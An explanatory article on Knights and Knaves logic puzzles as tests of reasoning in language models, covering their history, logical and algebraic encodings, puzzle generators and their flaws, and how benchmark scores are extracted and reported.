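# Logic Puzzles as Tests of Reasoning in Large Language Models: Knights and Knaves and Related Tasks

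## Knights and Knaves puzzles and what solving them takes

Knights and Knaves puzzles are logic puzzles set on an island where every inhabitant is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. A visitor hears a few inhabitants speak, mostly about one another, and has to work out who is which. The puzzles need no outside knowledge, and anyone can check an answer against the statements, so researchers use them to test whether language models can reason deductively.

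The names come from the logician Raymond Smullyan, who set out the rules in *What Is the Name of This Book?* (1978) and began with a puzzle he called an "old problem". A stranger asks A whether he is a knight or a knave but cannot make out the reply. B says that A called himself a knave, and C says that B is lying. Nobody on the island can say "I am a knave", because a knight would be lying and a knave would be telling the truth. So B lied and is a knave, C is a knight, and A could be either.

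Ciraulo and Maschio's *Solving Knights-and-Knaves with one equation* (2020) traces knights and knaves puzzles to Maurice Kraitchik's *Mathematical Recreations*, citing the 1953 edition. Kraitchik's two peoples are the Arbus and the Bosnins. But the philosopher Nelson Goodman had published a puzzle of this kind in the *Boston Post* in June 1931, which the Philosophie.ch bibliography lists as "The Truth-Tellers and the Liars". Futility Closet's *A Confusing Country* (2021) reprints it, with Goodman's later remark that none of his writings had circulated more widely. In Goodman's puzzle, nobles tell the truth and hunters lie. Ali claims that Ahmed called himself a hunter, which neither a noble nor a hunter could do, so Ali is a hunter, and his claim that Azab is a hunter must also be false.

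Some puzzles of this kind have no solution or more than one. Smullyan's old problem does not determine whether A is a knight or a knave. In another of his puzzles A says, "Either I am a knave or else two plus two equals five", which neither a knight nor a knave could say, so no solution exists. Tests for language models usually include only puzzles with a single solution.

### Solving a puzzle by supposition

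Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire*, built a test of 2,400 Knights and Knaves puzzles. In their example, Greeny says "Pinky is a knave", Bluey says "I am a knight", and Pinky says "Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave".

Bluey's statement doesn't help, since a knight and a knave would both make it. A solver can start by assuming that Pinky is a knight. Pinky's statement is then true, so Greeny is a knight, and Greeny's statement that Pinky is a knave is also true. This contradicts the assumption, so Pinky must be a knave. Greeny said this, so Greeny is a knight. Pinky's statement is false, but a solver can go wrong here by taking both of its parts to be false. A false "X and Y" means only that at least one part is false. Since Greeny is a knight, the false part must be "Bluey is a knave", so Bluey is a knight. The solution is therefore that Bluey and Greeny are knights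 and Pinky is a knave.

Scholz (2025), in *Exploring the Limitations of LLMs Logical Reasoning Capabilities Using Knights and Knaves*, a master's thesis from the University of Groningen, describes the general procedure. The solver assumes a type for the first character, follows the consequences, and switches the type if they lead to a contradiction. If the consequences don't settle every character's type, the solver assumes a type for the next undecided character and continues. With more characters, these assumptions nest inside one another, and the solver has to remember which conclusions depend on which assumption. According to Mondorf and Plank, this is what distinguishes these puzzles from most tests of deduction, where the solver may take every premise as true.

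### The same puzzle as a logical formula

Write Pᵢ for "character i is a knight" and Qᵢ for whatever character i says. A knight's statement is true and a knave's is false, so Pᵢ and Qᵢ are either both true or both false. Logicians write this as Pᵢ ⇔ Qᵢ, read "Pᵢ if and only if Qᵢ". The whole puzzle is the conjunction of these conditions:

(P₁ ⇔ Q₁) ∧ (P₂ ⇔ Q₂) ∧ … ∧ (Pₙ ⇔ Qₙ)

where ∧ means "and". With Greeny as 1, Bluey as 2, Pinky as 3 and ¬ for "not", the example becomes:

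(P₁ ⇔ ¬P₃) ∧ (P₂ ⇔ P₂) ∧ (P₃ ⇔ (P₁ ∧ ¬P₂))

The middle condition is always true, so Bluey's remark doesn't help solve the puzzle. (Mondorf and Plank shorten it to P₂, which strictly asserts that Bluey is a knight. This is harmless here because the other two conditions already force that result.) This encoding is standard. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) use the same formula in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, and *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses it so that a solver program can check models' conclusions.

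A puzzle with three characters has only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible assignments of knight or knave, so a solver can check them all instead of reasoning from a supposition.

| Greeny | Bluey | Pinky | P₁ ⇔ ¬P₃ | P₃ ⇔ (P₁ ∧ ¬P₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | knight | fails | fails |
| **knight** | **knight** | **knave** | **holds** | **holds** |
| knight | knave | knight | fails | holds |
| knight | knave | knave | holds | fails |
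| knave | knight | knight | holds | fails |
| knave | knight | knave | fails | holds |
| knave | knave | knight | holds | fails |
| knave | knave | knave | fails | holds |

Only the second row passes both conditions. The table also establishes something that the finished answer does not, namely that no other solution exists.

### Satisfiability and NP-completeness

A puzzle has a solution exactly when some assignment of true and false to its variables makes its formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists for any given logical formula is the satisfiability problem, or SAT. An assignment that makes the formula true is called a witness, and it can be checked quickly even when it takes a long time to find.

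NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have witnesses that a computer can check quickly. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP translates into it efficiently, so a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, the first such result (*Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles*, 2018). Whether a fast method exists is the P versus NP question, which Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, described as still open on 25 November 2026. Two days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP≠VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls a "warmup" to P versus NP.

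Scholz shows that deciding whether a Knights and Knaves puzzle has a solution is NP-hard by translating 3-SAT into such puzzles. Translating the puzzles into SAT would not show this, since easy problems translate into SAT too. 3-SAT is an NP-complete version of SAT in which a formula is a list of clauses, such as "a or not-b or c", that must all be true. Each variable becomes an islander who says "I am a knight", which both knights and knaves can say. Each clause becomes an islander who denies every part of it and adds "I am a knave". For "a or not-b or c", this islander says, "a is a knave, b is a knight, c is a knave, and I am a knave." No knight could say that, so the speaker is a knave and the statement is false. Its last part is true, so at least one of the other three parts must be false, which happens exactly when the clause is true. The puzzle therefore has a solution if and only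 if the formula does.

The connection to SAT is a weak reason to treat scores on the puzzles in actual use as a sign of reasoning ability, though Xie and colleagues cite it as one. NP-completeness concerns how the work grows, in the worst case, as puzzles get larger without limit, so it has no bearing on puzzles with a small, fixed number of characters. The puzzles that Xie and colleagues released have two to eight characters. Eight characters give 256 assignments with eight statements each, or at most 2,048 small checks, which any computer finishes in an instant. Even eighteen characters give only 262,144 assignments. A person, or a model that works in words, still has to complete a series of steps that depend on one another without making a mistake in any of them.

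### Why the kind of statement matters

Puzzles with the same number of characters can differ greatly in difficulty, depending on which logical words the characters use. Ciraulo and Maschio show why by turning statements into arithmetic. They write 1 for a knight or a true statement and 0 for a knave or a false one, and add modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. If A makes a statement with truth value p, this gives the equation a = p, where a is A's value. The logical words translate as follows.

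| Statement | Arithmetic form |
|---|---|
| not p | p + 1 |
| p if and only if q | p + q + 1 |
| p and q | pq |
| p or q | pq + p + q |
| if p then q | pq + p + 1 |

The equations in the first two rows contain only sums, so they are parity equations, which fix whether the number of knights in some group is odd or even. A solver can handle them by elimination, the school method of substituting one equation into another. In Ciraulo and Maschio's opening example, First says that Third is a knave. Second says the same, and adds that First and Third are of different types. The equations are a = c + 1, b = c + 1 and b = a + c. Putting the first into the last gives b = c + 1 + c = 1, then c = 0, then a = 1, without assuming anyone's type. The work grows roughly with the cube of the number of characters, so a hundred characters would take about a million steps, whereas a full table would have more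 than 10³⁰ rows.

The other three rows contain the product pq, which elimination alone cannot handle. In the Greeny puzzle, with g, b and p for the three characters, Greeny's accusation gives p = g + 1 and Bluey's remark gives b = b, which together leave four possible assignments. Pinky's "and" statement gives p = g(b + 1), and substituting the first equation into it leaves gb = 1, so Greeny and Bluey are both knights. A single product is easy to handle, but puzzles with many products that share characters can be hard. Scholz's translation from 3-SAT needs only "and" and "not" to produce puzzles for which nobody knows a fast general method.

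When a knave says "X and Y", the solver has to consider alternatives, because either part could be false. A knave's "X or Y" means both parts are false, and a knave's "if X then Y" means X is true and Y is false. The last two forms leave alternatives when the speaker is a knight.

If every statement just calls another character a knight or a knave, the puzzle can't have exactly one solution, because switching everybody's type turns any solution into another. A unique solution requires at least one other kind of statement. The solution can also depend on the meaning of "or". Smullyan warns that his "either/or" allows both halves to be true, so when A says "Either I am a knave or B is a knight", both must be knights. If "or" excludes the case where both halves hold, the equation becomes a = (a + 1) + b, which makes B a knight and leaves A undecided.

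### Language models and three routes to an answer

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by generating text piece by piece. The prompt is the text a user gives it, here the rules, the statements and the question. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers when a checker accepts them. OpenAI introduced the category of reasoning models in September 2024. Scholz points out, from the developers' account of DeepSeek-R1, that the "thinking" is ordinary generated text, which the interface hides by default.

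Written steps matter for puzzles like these. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the moment to stop depend on what the search has found so far. Supposition fits that definition closely. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it generates, so it cannot carry out a search of unlimited length while generating a single piece. By writing steps down and reading them back, it can take as many as a puzzle needs. This limit applies to puzzles of unbounded size, so a large network may still be able to solve a three-character puzzle without writing any steps.

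A model may reach a correct answer by deduction, pattern-based reasoning or memorisation. Deduction means deriving the answer from the statements by supposition, enumeration, algebra or another valid method. Pattern-based reasoning means matching the puzzle to a familiar template and applying the template's solution. Memorisation means recalling a stored puzzle and its answer, which can happen when the training data contain test items or close copies of them, a problem known as contamination. Nwadike and colleagues draw a similar distinction, calling pattern completion "comprehension", and note that practice can move a task from one kind to another. For example, a solver may have to work out the fourth question of some type but need only a familiar association to answer the 10,001st.

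A correct answer to the Greeny puzzle doesn't show whether a model deduced it, memorised it or used a shortcut. One shortcut is to believe each speaker in turn, unless an earlier speaker has already exposed them as a knave. Greeny is then a knight, so Pinky is a knave, and Bluey, who claims to be a knight, is one. This is the correct answer, but the shortcut ignores what Pinky said. If one word is changed so that Pinky says "Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a *knight*", the only solution is that Greeny is a knight and the other two are knaves, but the shortcut still makes Bluey a knight. A model that had memorised the original answer would make the same mistake.

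Altering a puzzle exposes some models that answer correctly without reasoning, but not all of them. Xie and colleagues sort behaviour into solving by memorisation, solving by reasoning and not solving, and count a model as memorising if it answers correctly but fails on slightly altered versions. A model that has learned enough templates might pass that check and count as reasoning under their scheme, though Nwadike and colleagues might call what it does comprehension. The boundary is blurred in people too. Someone who has learned that no islander can say "I am a knave" will use that fact without proving it again, and this is still deduction. Unlike the lazy rule, a sound shortcut is valid wherever it applies.

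A wrong answer is also ambiguous. A falling score on larger puzzles could mean that the model has no method, or that it has a sound one but applies it unreliably. Scholz suggests that a model may have a small, constant chance of making an invalid step, which would cause more errors on longer puzzles even if its method is right. With a 1% chance of error at each step, a 100-step solution would be free of errors only about 37% of the time.

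## How the puzzles for these tests are generated

Researchers usually generate these puzzles with a program, which can make as many as they want, each with its answer. Such programs existed before the tests. *Knights and Knaves Puzzle Generator* (Lah, Klemencic and Hafner, 2009) presents an interactive one that writes puzzles in English, Esperanto and French.

### From random statements to a finished puzzle

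A data set on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, contains a two-character puzzle small enough to follow from start to finish. In it, sages tell the truth and fools lie.

The program first draws a random statement for each character from a list of permitted forms. At this point the characters have numbers instead of names, and their statements are in a short code instead of English. For example, character 0 gets the code for "1 is lying", and character 1 gets the code for "0 is telling the truth or 1 is telling the truth".

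The program then solves the puzzle by trying all four assignments. If both characters are sages, character 0 has made a false statement, which a sage can't do. If only character 0 is a sage, character 1 is a fool whose "or" statement is true, which is also impossible. If both are fools, character 0 has told the truth by calling character 1 a liar, so this assignment fails too. Both statements fit only if character 0 is a fool and character 1 is a sage.

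Exactly one assignment works, so the program keeps the puzzle. If none or more than one had worked, it would have discarded the statements and drawn new ones. The program picks names and sentence templates only after this check. Character 0 becomes Zoey, who says "Riley is a fool", and character 1 becomes Riley, who says "Zoey is a sage or Riley is a sage". The program stores the answer, that Zoey is a fool and Riley is a sage, with the text.

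A program that draws puzzles at random has to discard many of them because they don't have exactly one solution. Xie and colleagues drew 100,000 random eight-character puzzles and found that about 30% had exactly one solution. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Each of the 256 possible assignments of knights and knaves has to be consistent with eight statements, and it is consistent with each about half the time. Its chance of being a solution is therefore about 1 in 256, so a puzzle has one solution on average. If the assignments passed or failed independently, about 37% of puzzles would have exactly one solution and another 37% would have none. They aren't quite independent, since two assignments that differ in one character give most statements the same truth value.

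### What the one-solution filter does

The filter exists so that a program can mark answers against a single key. It also changes which puzzles end up in the test.

Puzzles made only of accusations never have exactly one solution, as shown in the previous section, so the generator rejects them all. Arithmetic modulo 2 shows which other statements still hold when everybody switches type, which adds 1 to each character's value. The accusation a = c + 1 still holds because both sides increase by 1, and so does "I am a knight", which is a = a. The equivalence a = b + c + 1 no longer holds, because the left side increases by 1 and the right side by 2, which counts as 0. A conjunction stops holding when exactly one of its halves is true. A generator limited to accusations and "I am a knight" would therefore run forever without producing a puzzle.

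The filter also makes the puzzles a little easier. A solver that knows there is only one solution can stop at the first assignment that fits, without checking the rest. It may also use the uniqueness of the solution as a clue. For example, if a character says only "I am a knight" and nobody mentions that character, either type would fit, so the filter removes any such puzzle.

A test could keep the undetermined puzzles instead and accept "cannot tell" as an answer. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Knights and Knaves Puzzle Generator with Not All Statements Determined* makes puzzles in which at least one inhabitant's type cannot be worked out. Mondorf and Plank suggest adding puzzles with no solution or several solutions, but their own test includes no such puzzles.

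### Web of Lies

Another way to get a single answer out of accusations is to tell the solver whether one person is honest. Web of Lies does this. It is a task in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests that Google researchers and outside contributors published in 2022. A typical question would be "Ana tells the truth. Ben says Ana lies. Cleo says Ben lies. Does Cleo tell the truth?" Ana is honest, so Ben is lying, so Cleo is honest.

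Solving this takes much less reasoning than solving a Knights and Knaves puzzle. The solver never has to make an assumption, because the first sentence gives a starting point and each later sentence settles one more person. The solver can also just count the "lies" in the chain. Only "lies" flips the answer, so if the first person is honest, the last person is honest exactly when the number of "lies" is even. Because the question is yes or no, guessing gets about half of them right.

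Web of Lies stayed hard for large models for a few months. They scored near 50% when they had to answer at once. In October 2022, researchers compiled BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of tasks that earlier models had failed, and prompted models to write out their steps. The largest models then got nearly every Web of Lies question right, which is about what one would expect of a task made of many trivial steps in a fixed order.

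Its successors make the chain harder to follow. LiveBench, a 2024 benchmark whose maintainers replace questions regularly to limit contamination, identifies people by location ("the person at the museum") and mixes in irrelevant remarks. Each question covers three people, so a random guess is right one time in eight. BIG-Bench Extra Hard, from 2025, adds questions in which some people's honesty can't be determined, so "unknown" can be the right answer.

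The harder version stayed difficult for longer, though part of the difficulty came from the instructions. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, gave the BIG-Bench Extra Hard version to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. It scored 52.5% with a prompt that already contained worked examples and a request to think step by step. They then trained a smaller model to write better instructions, leaving Gemini 2.5 Flash unchanged, and the score rose to 90.12%. The test had fewer than 50 questions, but the gain is far larger than the margins of error, which were 7 to 8 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash could evidently answer most of these questions all along, so its score near 50% under one prompt was a poor measure of its limits.

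### Four generators

The generators that researchers use most differ mainly in which statements they allow and in how they control difficulty.

Mondorf and Plank built TruthQuest, the 2,400-puzzle test from the previous section, to compare how models handle different kinds of statement, such as whether a model that can reason with "and" has more trouble with "if". The puzzles use three sets of statements. Set S has "I am a knight", accusations and conjunctions ("X is a knight and Y is a knave"). Set I introduces implications ("if X is a knight, then Y is a knave"), and set E introduces equivalences ("if and only if"). None of the sets contains "or". For each set, they made 200 puzzles at each size from three to six characters, which gives twelve groups.

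Xie and colleagues allow more variety by building each statement as a tree. Each leaf is a simple claim that somebody is lying or telling the truth, and the other nodes are "not", "and", "or", "if … then" and "if and only if". Two settings limit the tree's width, which is the number of claims one connective may join, and its depth, which is the number of levels. The released puzzles use a width and depth of two, so a character makes one simple claim, denies one, or joins two. Larger settings would allow nested statements such as "if X is a knight, then Y is a knave or Z is a knight".

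Their generator can also alter a puzzle it has made. In one of their examples, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave, and Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is. Jacob's statement gives j = o + j + 1, so o = 1 and Oliver is a knight. Oliver's statement is therefore true, so Jacob is a knave. The program then changes one leaf, so that Oliver says Jacob is a *knight*, and solves the puzzle again. Oliver is still a knight, but now Jacob is too. The program keeps an altered puzzle only if the puzzle has exactly one solution and that solution differs from the original, and it stops after 2,000 attempts. It can also replace a character's whole statement, or keep the logic the same and change the names, the order of the statements or the words "knight" and "knave".

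Scholz works in the opposite order and picks the solution first. The program assigns everyone a type at random and decides whom each person will talk about. Then it writes statements that fit those types, so that all of a truth-teller's claims are true and at least one of a liar's is false. Every puzzle should therefore have a solution, and the filter only has to remove puzzles with more than one. Each person talks about the same number of others and is mentioned by at least one other person. The last rule matters for measuring difficulty, because without it a puzzle with ten people might really be about only four of them.

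Scholz's puzzles vary far more in their surface details than in their logic. The only connectives are "and" and "not", but the program draws from 6,872 first names, 45 job titles and ten kinds of place. For example, a puzzle may be set in a country where chefs lie and hairdressers tell the truth. Scholz made 600 puzzles with three to five people and 8,700 with six to seventeen, skipping the sizes fourteen and fifteen to save money.

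Reasoning Gym, an open-source library from 2025, pairs puzzle generators with automatic checkers so that developers can train models on the puzzles. Its Knights and Knaves task adapts Xie and colleagues' generator. The user chooses the number of characters, the width and the depth, and the program makes puzzles on demand.

| | Characters | Connectives | Talk about oneself | How difficulty varies |
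|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthQuest (Mondorf and Plank) | 3 to 6 | and, if … then, if and only if | "I am a knight", in set S | characters, set of statements |
| Xie and colleagues | 2 to 8 | not, and, or, if … then, if and only if | yes, except "I am lying" | characters, width, depth |
| Scholz | 3 to 13, 16 and 17 | not, and | no | characters, people per statement |
| Reasoning Gym | chosen by user | as in Xie and colleagues | as in Xie and colleagues | characters, width, depth |

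### Faults in generated puzzles

There are few distinct small puzzles. With two characters there are only four assignments, and statements that are true under the same assignments are logically equivalent. Each character therefore has 16 possible statements, which gives 256 possible pairs. If a pair has exactly one solution, that solution can be any of the four assignments, and each of the other three must conflict with the first statement, the second or both. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 puzzles, and any other two-character puzzle with one solution is a rewording of one of these.

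Xie and colleagues noticed the shortage and released only 200 two-character training puzzles instead of the usual 1,000. The 100 test and 50 validation puzzles still bring the total to 350, so many of them must be logical duplicates, and a model trained on the 200 has probably already seen the logic of much of the test set. The shortage also limits leaf changes. The team's program found a valid one for only 76% of the two-character training puzzles, but for all of those with seven or eight characters.

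Randomly generated statements are sometimes absurd. Xie and colleagues' program skips "I am lying" and conjunctions with two identical halves, but it allows some statements that are always true or always false. In their own five-character example, Isabella says "Alexander is a knight if and only if Alexander is a knave". That is false whatever Alexander is, so the solver can tell that Isabella is a knave without using any other statement. A larger set on Hugging Face, in the same format, has characters who say "Evelyn is a knave and Evelyn is a knight" or "Sofia is a knave or Sofia is a knight". The second is always true, so its speaker must be a knight. Of the twelve ten-character puzzles numbered 100 to 111 in that set, at least seven contain a statement of one of these kinds. Their answers are still correct, but the solver has fewer than ten characters left to work out.

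The English can be odd too. Characters often refer to themselves by name, as Riley and Oliver do above, so a reader has to notice that the speaker is the person named. Scholz's puzzles have lines such as "Duff is not a hairdresser and moreover, Randall is not a hairdresser."

Wording like this can change the answer. In that puzzle chefs lie, and the solution is that Kelsi is a hairdresser while Randall and Duff are chefs. Randall says that Duff is a hairdresser and additionally that Kelsi is not a chef. As a single statement this is false, because Duff is a chef. But somebody might reasonably hear two statements. A liar would then have to be lying in both, and Randall's second statement is true. On that reading the puzzle has no solution. To prevent this, Scholz adds to the prompt that every utterance counts as one logical statement, and that a conjunction is false if at least one side is.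 Without such a rule, a defensible reading would be marked as a mistake in logic.

Wrong answer keys should be rare, because an exact solver produces or checks them, but a key can still be wrong if the puzzle given to the solver differs from the puzzle in the text. Scholz's printed pseudocode contains an error that could cause this. If all of a liar's earlier claims are true, the program should make the last one false. As printed, it draws again at random, so a liar with two claims would tell the truth in both one time in eight. The intended solution would then be wrong, and a check that only counts solutions would not always catch it. The error is probably only in the pseudocode, because the thesis states the rule correctly in words and OpenAI's o4-mini matched 99% of the keys on the smallest puzzles, which would be very unlikely if many keys were wrong.

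TruthQuest's notation has a similar oddity. The remark "I am a knight" translates to Pᵢ ⇔ Pᵢ, which constrains nothing, but Mondorf and Plank shorten it to Pᵢ, which forces the speaker to be a knight. If their solver had used the printed version, every character who claims to be a knight would be one in the answer key, and some puzzles with two solutions would have passed the filter with one of them as the key.

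One of the puzzles in their paper suggests that the solver did not use the constraint as printed. A says that C is a liar and B is a truth-teller, B says "I am a truth-teller", and C says that A is a truth-teller. C's statement means that A and C are of the same type. If A were a truth-teller, C would have to be a liar, so both are liars. A's statement is therefore false, and since C is a liar, B must be one too. This is the only solution. Under the printed constraint, B would have to be a truth-teller, so the puzzle would have no solution and the filter would have rejected it. Two other puzzles in the paper contain a remark like B's, but they have the same answer under either version of the constraint.

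So the mistake seems to be in the notation and not in the answer keys, though one puzzle isn't enough to confirm this for all 800 in set S, the only set with such remarks. Mondorf and Plank's research group in Munich, MaiNLP, has released the data as *TruthQuest*, which lists each puzzle's statements, logical form and solution. Users must share their contact details and promise not to republish it. Anyone with access could settle the question by solving the 800 puzzles again with the empty constraint and comparing the results with the keys.

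### What fresh puzzles protect against

Generating new puzzles protects a test against models recalling memorized answers. Xie and colleagues estimate that there are about 10²⁴ different eight-character puzzles even at width and depth two, so a newly generated one has almost certainly never appeared before.

That protection does not carry over to any particular file of generated puzzles. Once researchers post a set online, it can end up in training data, which is presumably why MaiNLP asks users not to republish TruthQuest. The same program also produces the same puzzles again if its settings and random seed, the number that starts the random draws, are unchanged. Anyone who wants new puzzles has to change the seed.

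Generating new puzzles does not stop a model from being familiar with the type. Smullyan's puzzles and their solutions have been in print since 1978, and anyone can run a public generator to make practice material. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a model on 80,000 puzzles with five to seven characters and tested it on 10,000 more. A model with that much practice can solve a new puzzle by applying what it learned from similar ones. Changing the names or job titles will not show whether it has learned a valid method or a set of templates. Adding more characters or a connective that was missing from the practice puzzles would be a better test, because templates that fit the old puzzles may not fit the new ones.

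## How answers are scored and results reported

Researchers usually count a Knights and Knaves puzzle as solved only if the model identifies every character correctly. Mondorf and Plank, Xie and colleagues, and Scholz all report the share of puzzles solved, called exact-match accuracy. This scoring is harsh but reasonable, because each puzzle has only one solution. Any other answer contradicts at least one statement, so the model could have caught the mistake by checking. Scholz's program also records how many characters the model identifies correctly in each puzzle, which gives its accuracy per character.

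### Why exact-match scores fall as puzzles grow

If a model gets each character right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it solves 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of two-character puzzles and 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of eight-character puzzles. The last column of the table shows the chance level, which is the expected score from tossing a coin for each character.

| Characters | 98% right per character | 90% right per character | Coin-tossing |
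|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 81% | 25% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 3.1% |
| 8 | 85% | 43% | 0.4% |
| 18 | 70% | 15% | 0.0004% |

A falling curve therefore does not necessarily mean that a model's reasoning has broken down. Xie and colleagues report that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 86% of eight-character puzzles and 67% of eighteen-character ones. A constant accuracy of 98% per character would produce almost the same scores. The best of the other models they tested solved at most 70% of two-character puzzles, or about 84% per character. At that rate they would have solved 24% of the eight-character puzzles, but they solved only 11%, so their accuracy per character must have fallen.

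These conversions assume that mistakes are independent, which is rarely true when a puzzle's characters talk about one another, because one wrong supposition can lead a model to misjudge several characters at once. A model that is right about 90% of characters could solve 90% of eight-character puzzles if it gets every character wrong in the other 10%, or only 20% if it never makes more than one mistake per puzzle. Reporting accuracy both per character and per puzzle would show how much the mistakes cluster.

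A model can score above chance without reasoning if some answers are much more common than others. Suppose each of three characters makes an "if" statement about the other two, such as "If B is a knight, then C is a knave". This is false for only one of the four combinations of B's and C's types, so most speakers are knights. There are 64 logically different puzzles of this form. Of these, 35 have a single solution, and in 20 of the 35 everybody is a knight. A model that always answered "knight" would score 57% on those 35 puzzles, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

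Mondorf and Plank's set I mixes "if" statements with other kinds. An uneven mix of truth-tellers and liars may help explain why Llama 2 7B, a small and weak model, scored 20% on the three-character puzzles in set I but 8% on those in set S, where "and" statements make liars more common. Scholz's generator should avoid most of this imbalance because it first picks at random who lies and who tells the truth.

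### Finding the answer in the reply

Models reply in ordinary text, so a program has to extract the answer. Xie and colleagues' prompt tells the model to end with the heading "CONCLUSION" and a numbered list of the characters' types. Their program searches this conclusion for each correct type, such as "Jacob is a knave", and marks the puzzle as solved if it finds them all. It would miss a correct answer worded as "Jacob lies". As they describe it, it would also accept a conclusion that calls Jacob a knave on one line and a knight on the next.

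Scholz's program allows more variation in format. Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes shortened job titles to single letters or put the whole answer on one line inside a box, and the program accepts such replies as long as the types remain distinguishable. Mondorf and Plank first try fixed text patterns, then pass the replies these miss to a small language model, Llama 3 8B, which only restates the conclusion in the required format. The results matched those of human readers in every reply they compared.

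Without such a check, a low score may reflect the program's failure to read the answers. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists how often pattern matching failed on several multiple-choice tests. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, pattern matching found no answer in 97.6% of the replies from one 1.7-billion-parameter model but almost never failed on several larger models. Overlooked conventions can also cause errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a program for a multilingual mathematics test that expected English decimal points, and so could misread numbers in French and German replies.

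A second model used to judge answers can make errors of its own. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) includes a hand check of 100 judgments by each of three models on school mathematics problems. Gemma 2 27B was too lenient, with a false-positive rate of 15%, and GPT-4o was too harsh, with a false-negative rate of 10%. Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong least often, at 4%. All the errors involved units of measurement. Knights and Knaves answers have no units and only two possible values per character, so they are much easier to judge correctly.

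### Missing answers

Some replies contain no usable answer. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that, in a hand check of 500 replies, the program extracted an answer from 98.7%. Of the failures, 47% gave several contradictory answers, 31% had the answer hidden among thousands of words, and 22% were faults such as endlessly repeated characters.

Researchers differ on how to treat replies that give no usable answer. For example, a model might attempt 100 three-character puzzles, solve 60, get 20 wrong and give no usable answer to the other 20.

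| Rule for the 20 missing answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 60% |
| Choose a random answer for the model | about 62.5% |
| Leave them out of the total | 75% |

*ABCD* (2026) replaces missing answers with random ones. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* excludes them because it attributes them to the models rather than to the program that reads the answers. That seems a better reason to count them as wrong. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) also excludes them, but only after a second model has tried to find an answer in the response. It reports how many are still missing, so a reader can recalculate the score under another rule.

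Missing answers are especially hard to score when they come from a length limit. Xie and colleagues stopped every reply at 2,048 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Scholz found that o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, used more reasoning tokens as the number of characters grew, so a fixed limit can cut off replies mainly on larger puzzles. Counting these replies as wrong makes the model seem to reason worse on large puzzles when it may only have run out of space, while leaving them out removes the hardest puzzles from the test.

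A model may also refuse to answer or say that the characters' identities can't be determined. On a puzzle with one solution, either response scores zero, just like a confident wrong answer, unless the scoring rewards abstaining, as some training methods do.

### Sampling error

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. For generated puzzles this pool exists, since the program can keep drawing from it. If a model solves a share p of n puzzles, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. A model that solves 60 of 100 puzzles has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, so its interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many puzzles.

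The formula works badly for small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. For 99 correct answers out of 100, it gives an upper limit of 101%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions. The Wilson interval is an alternative that stays between 0% and 100%. For the same score, it runs from about 94.6% to 99.8%.

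Sampling error matters more when somebody picks out the lowest of many scores. Scholz tested o4-mini on 93 combinations of puzzle size and number of people per statement, with 100 puzzles each. The lowest score was 60%, with seventeen characters and twelve people per statement. Even if o4-mini's true accuracy had been 72% for every combination, the lowest score would typically have been about 61%.

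The model's scores started at 99% and fell as the puzzles grew, so only the larger sizes were likely to produce the lowest score, and chance probably explains less of the result than this calculation suggests. The model also used unusually many reasoning tokens on the puzzles where it scored 60%, so that batch may have been harder than the neighbouring ones. Still, it would probably score higher on a new batch of 100 puzzles of the same size, so the general decline is better evidence than the lowest score.

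The same model can also give different answers to the same puzzle, because generating text involves random choices. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Repeating the test helps up to a point. In a worked example, Miller assumes that the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance, the square of the standard error, by a third, and no number of repeats cuts it by more than two thirds. Researchers with a puzzle generator can do better by using the extra replies on new puzzles, since doubling the number of puzzles halves the variance.

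Some researchers instead set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. In a simplified case where the answer is a single word, a model that would be right two times out of three becomes right every time, and one that would be right one time in three becomes wrong every time. This can change the average score as well as its variation.

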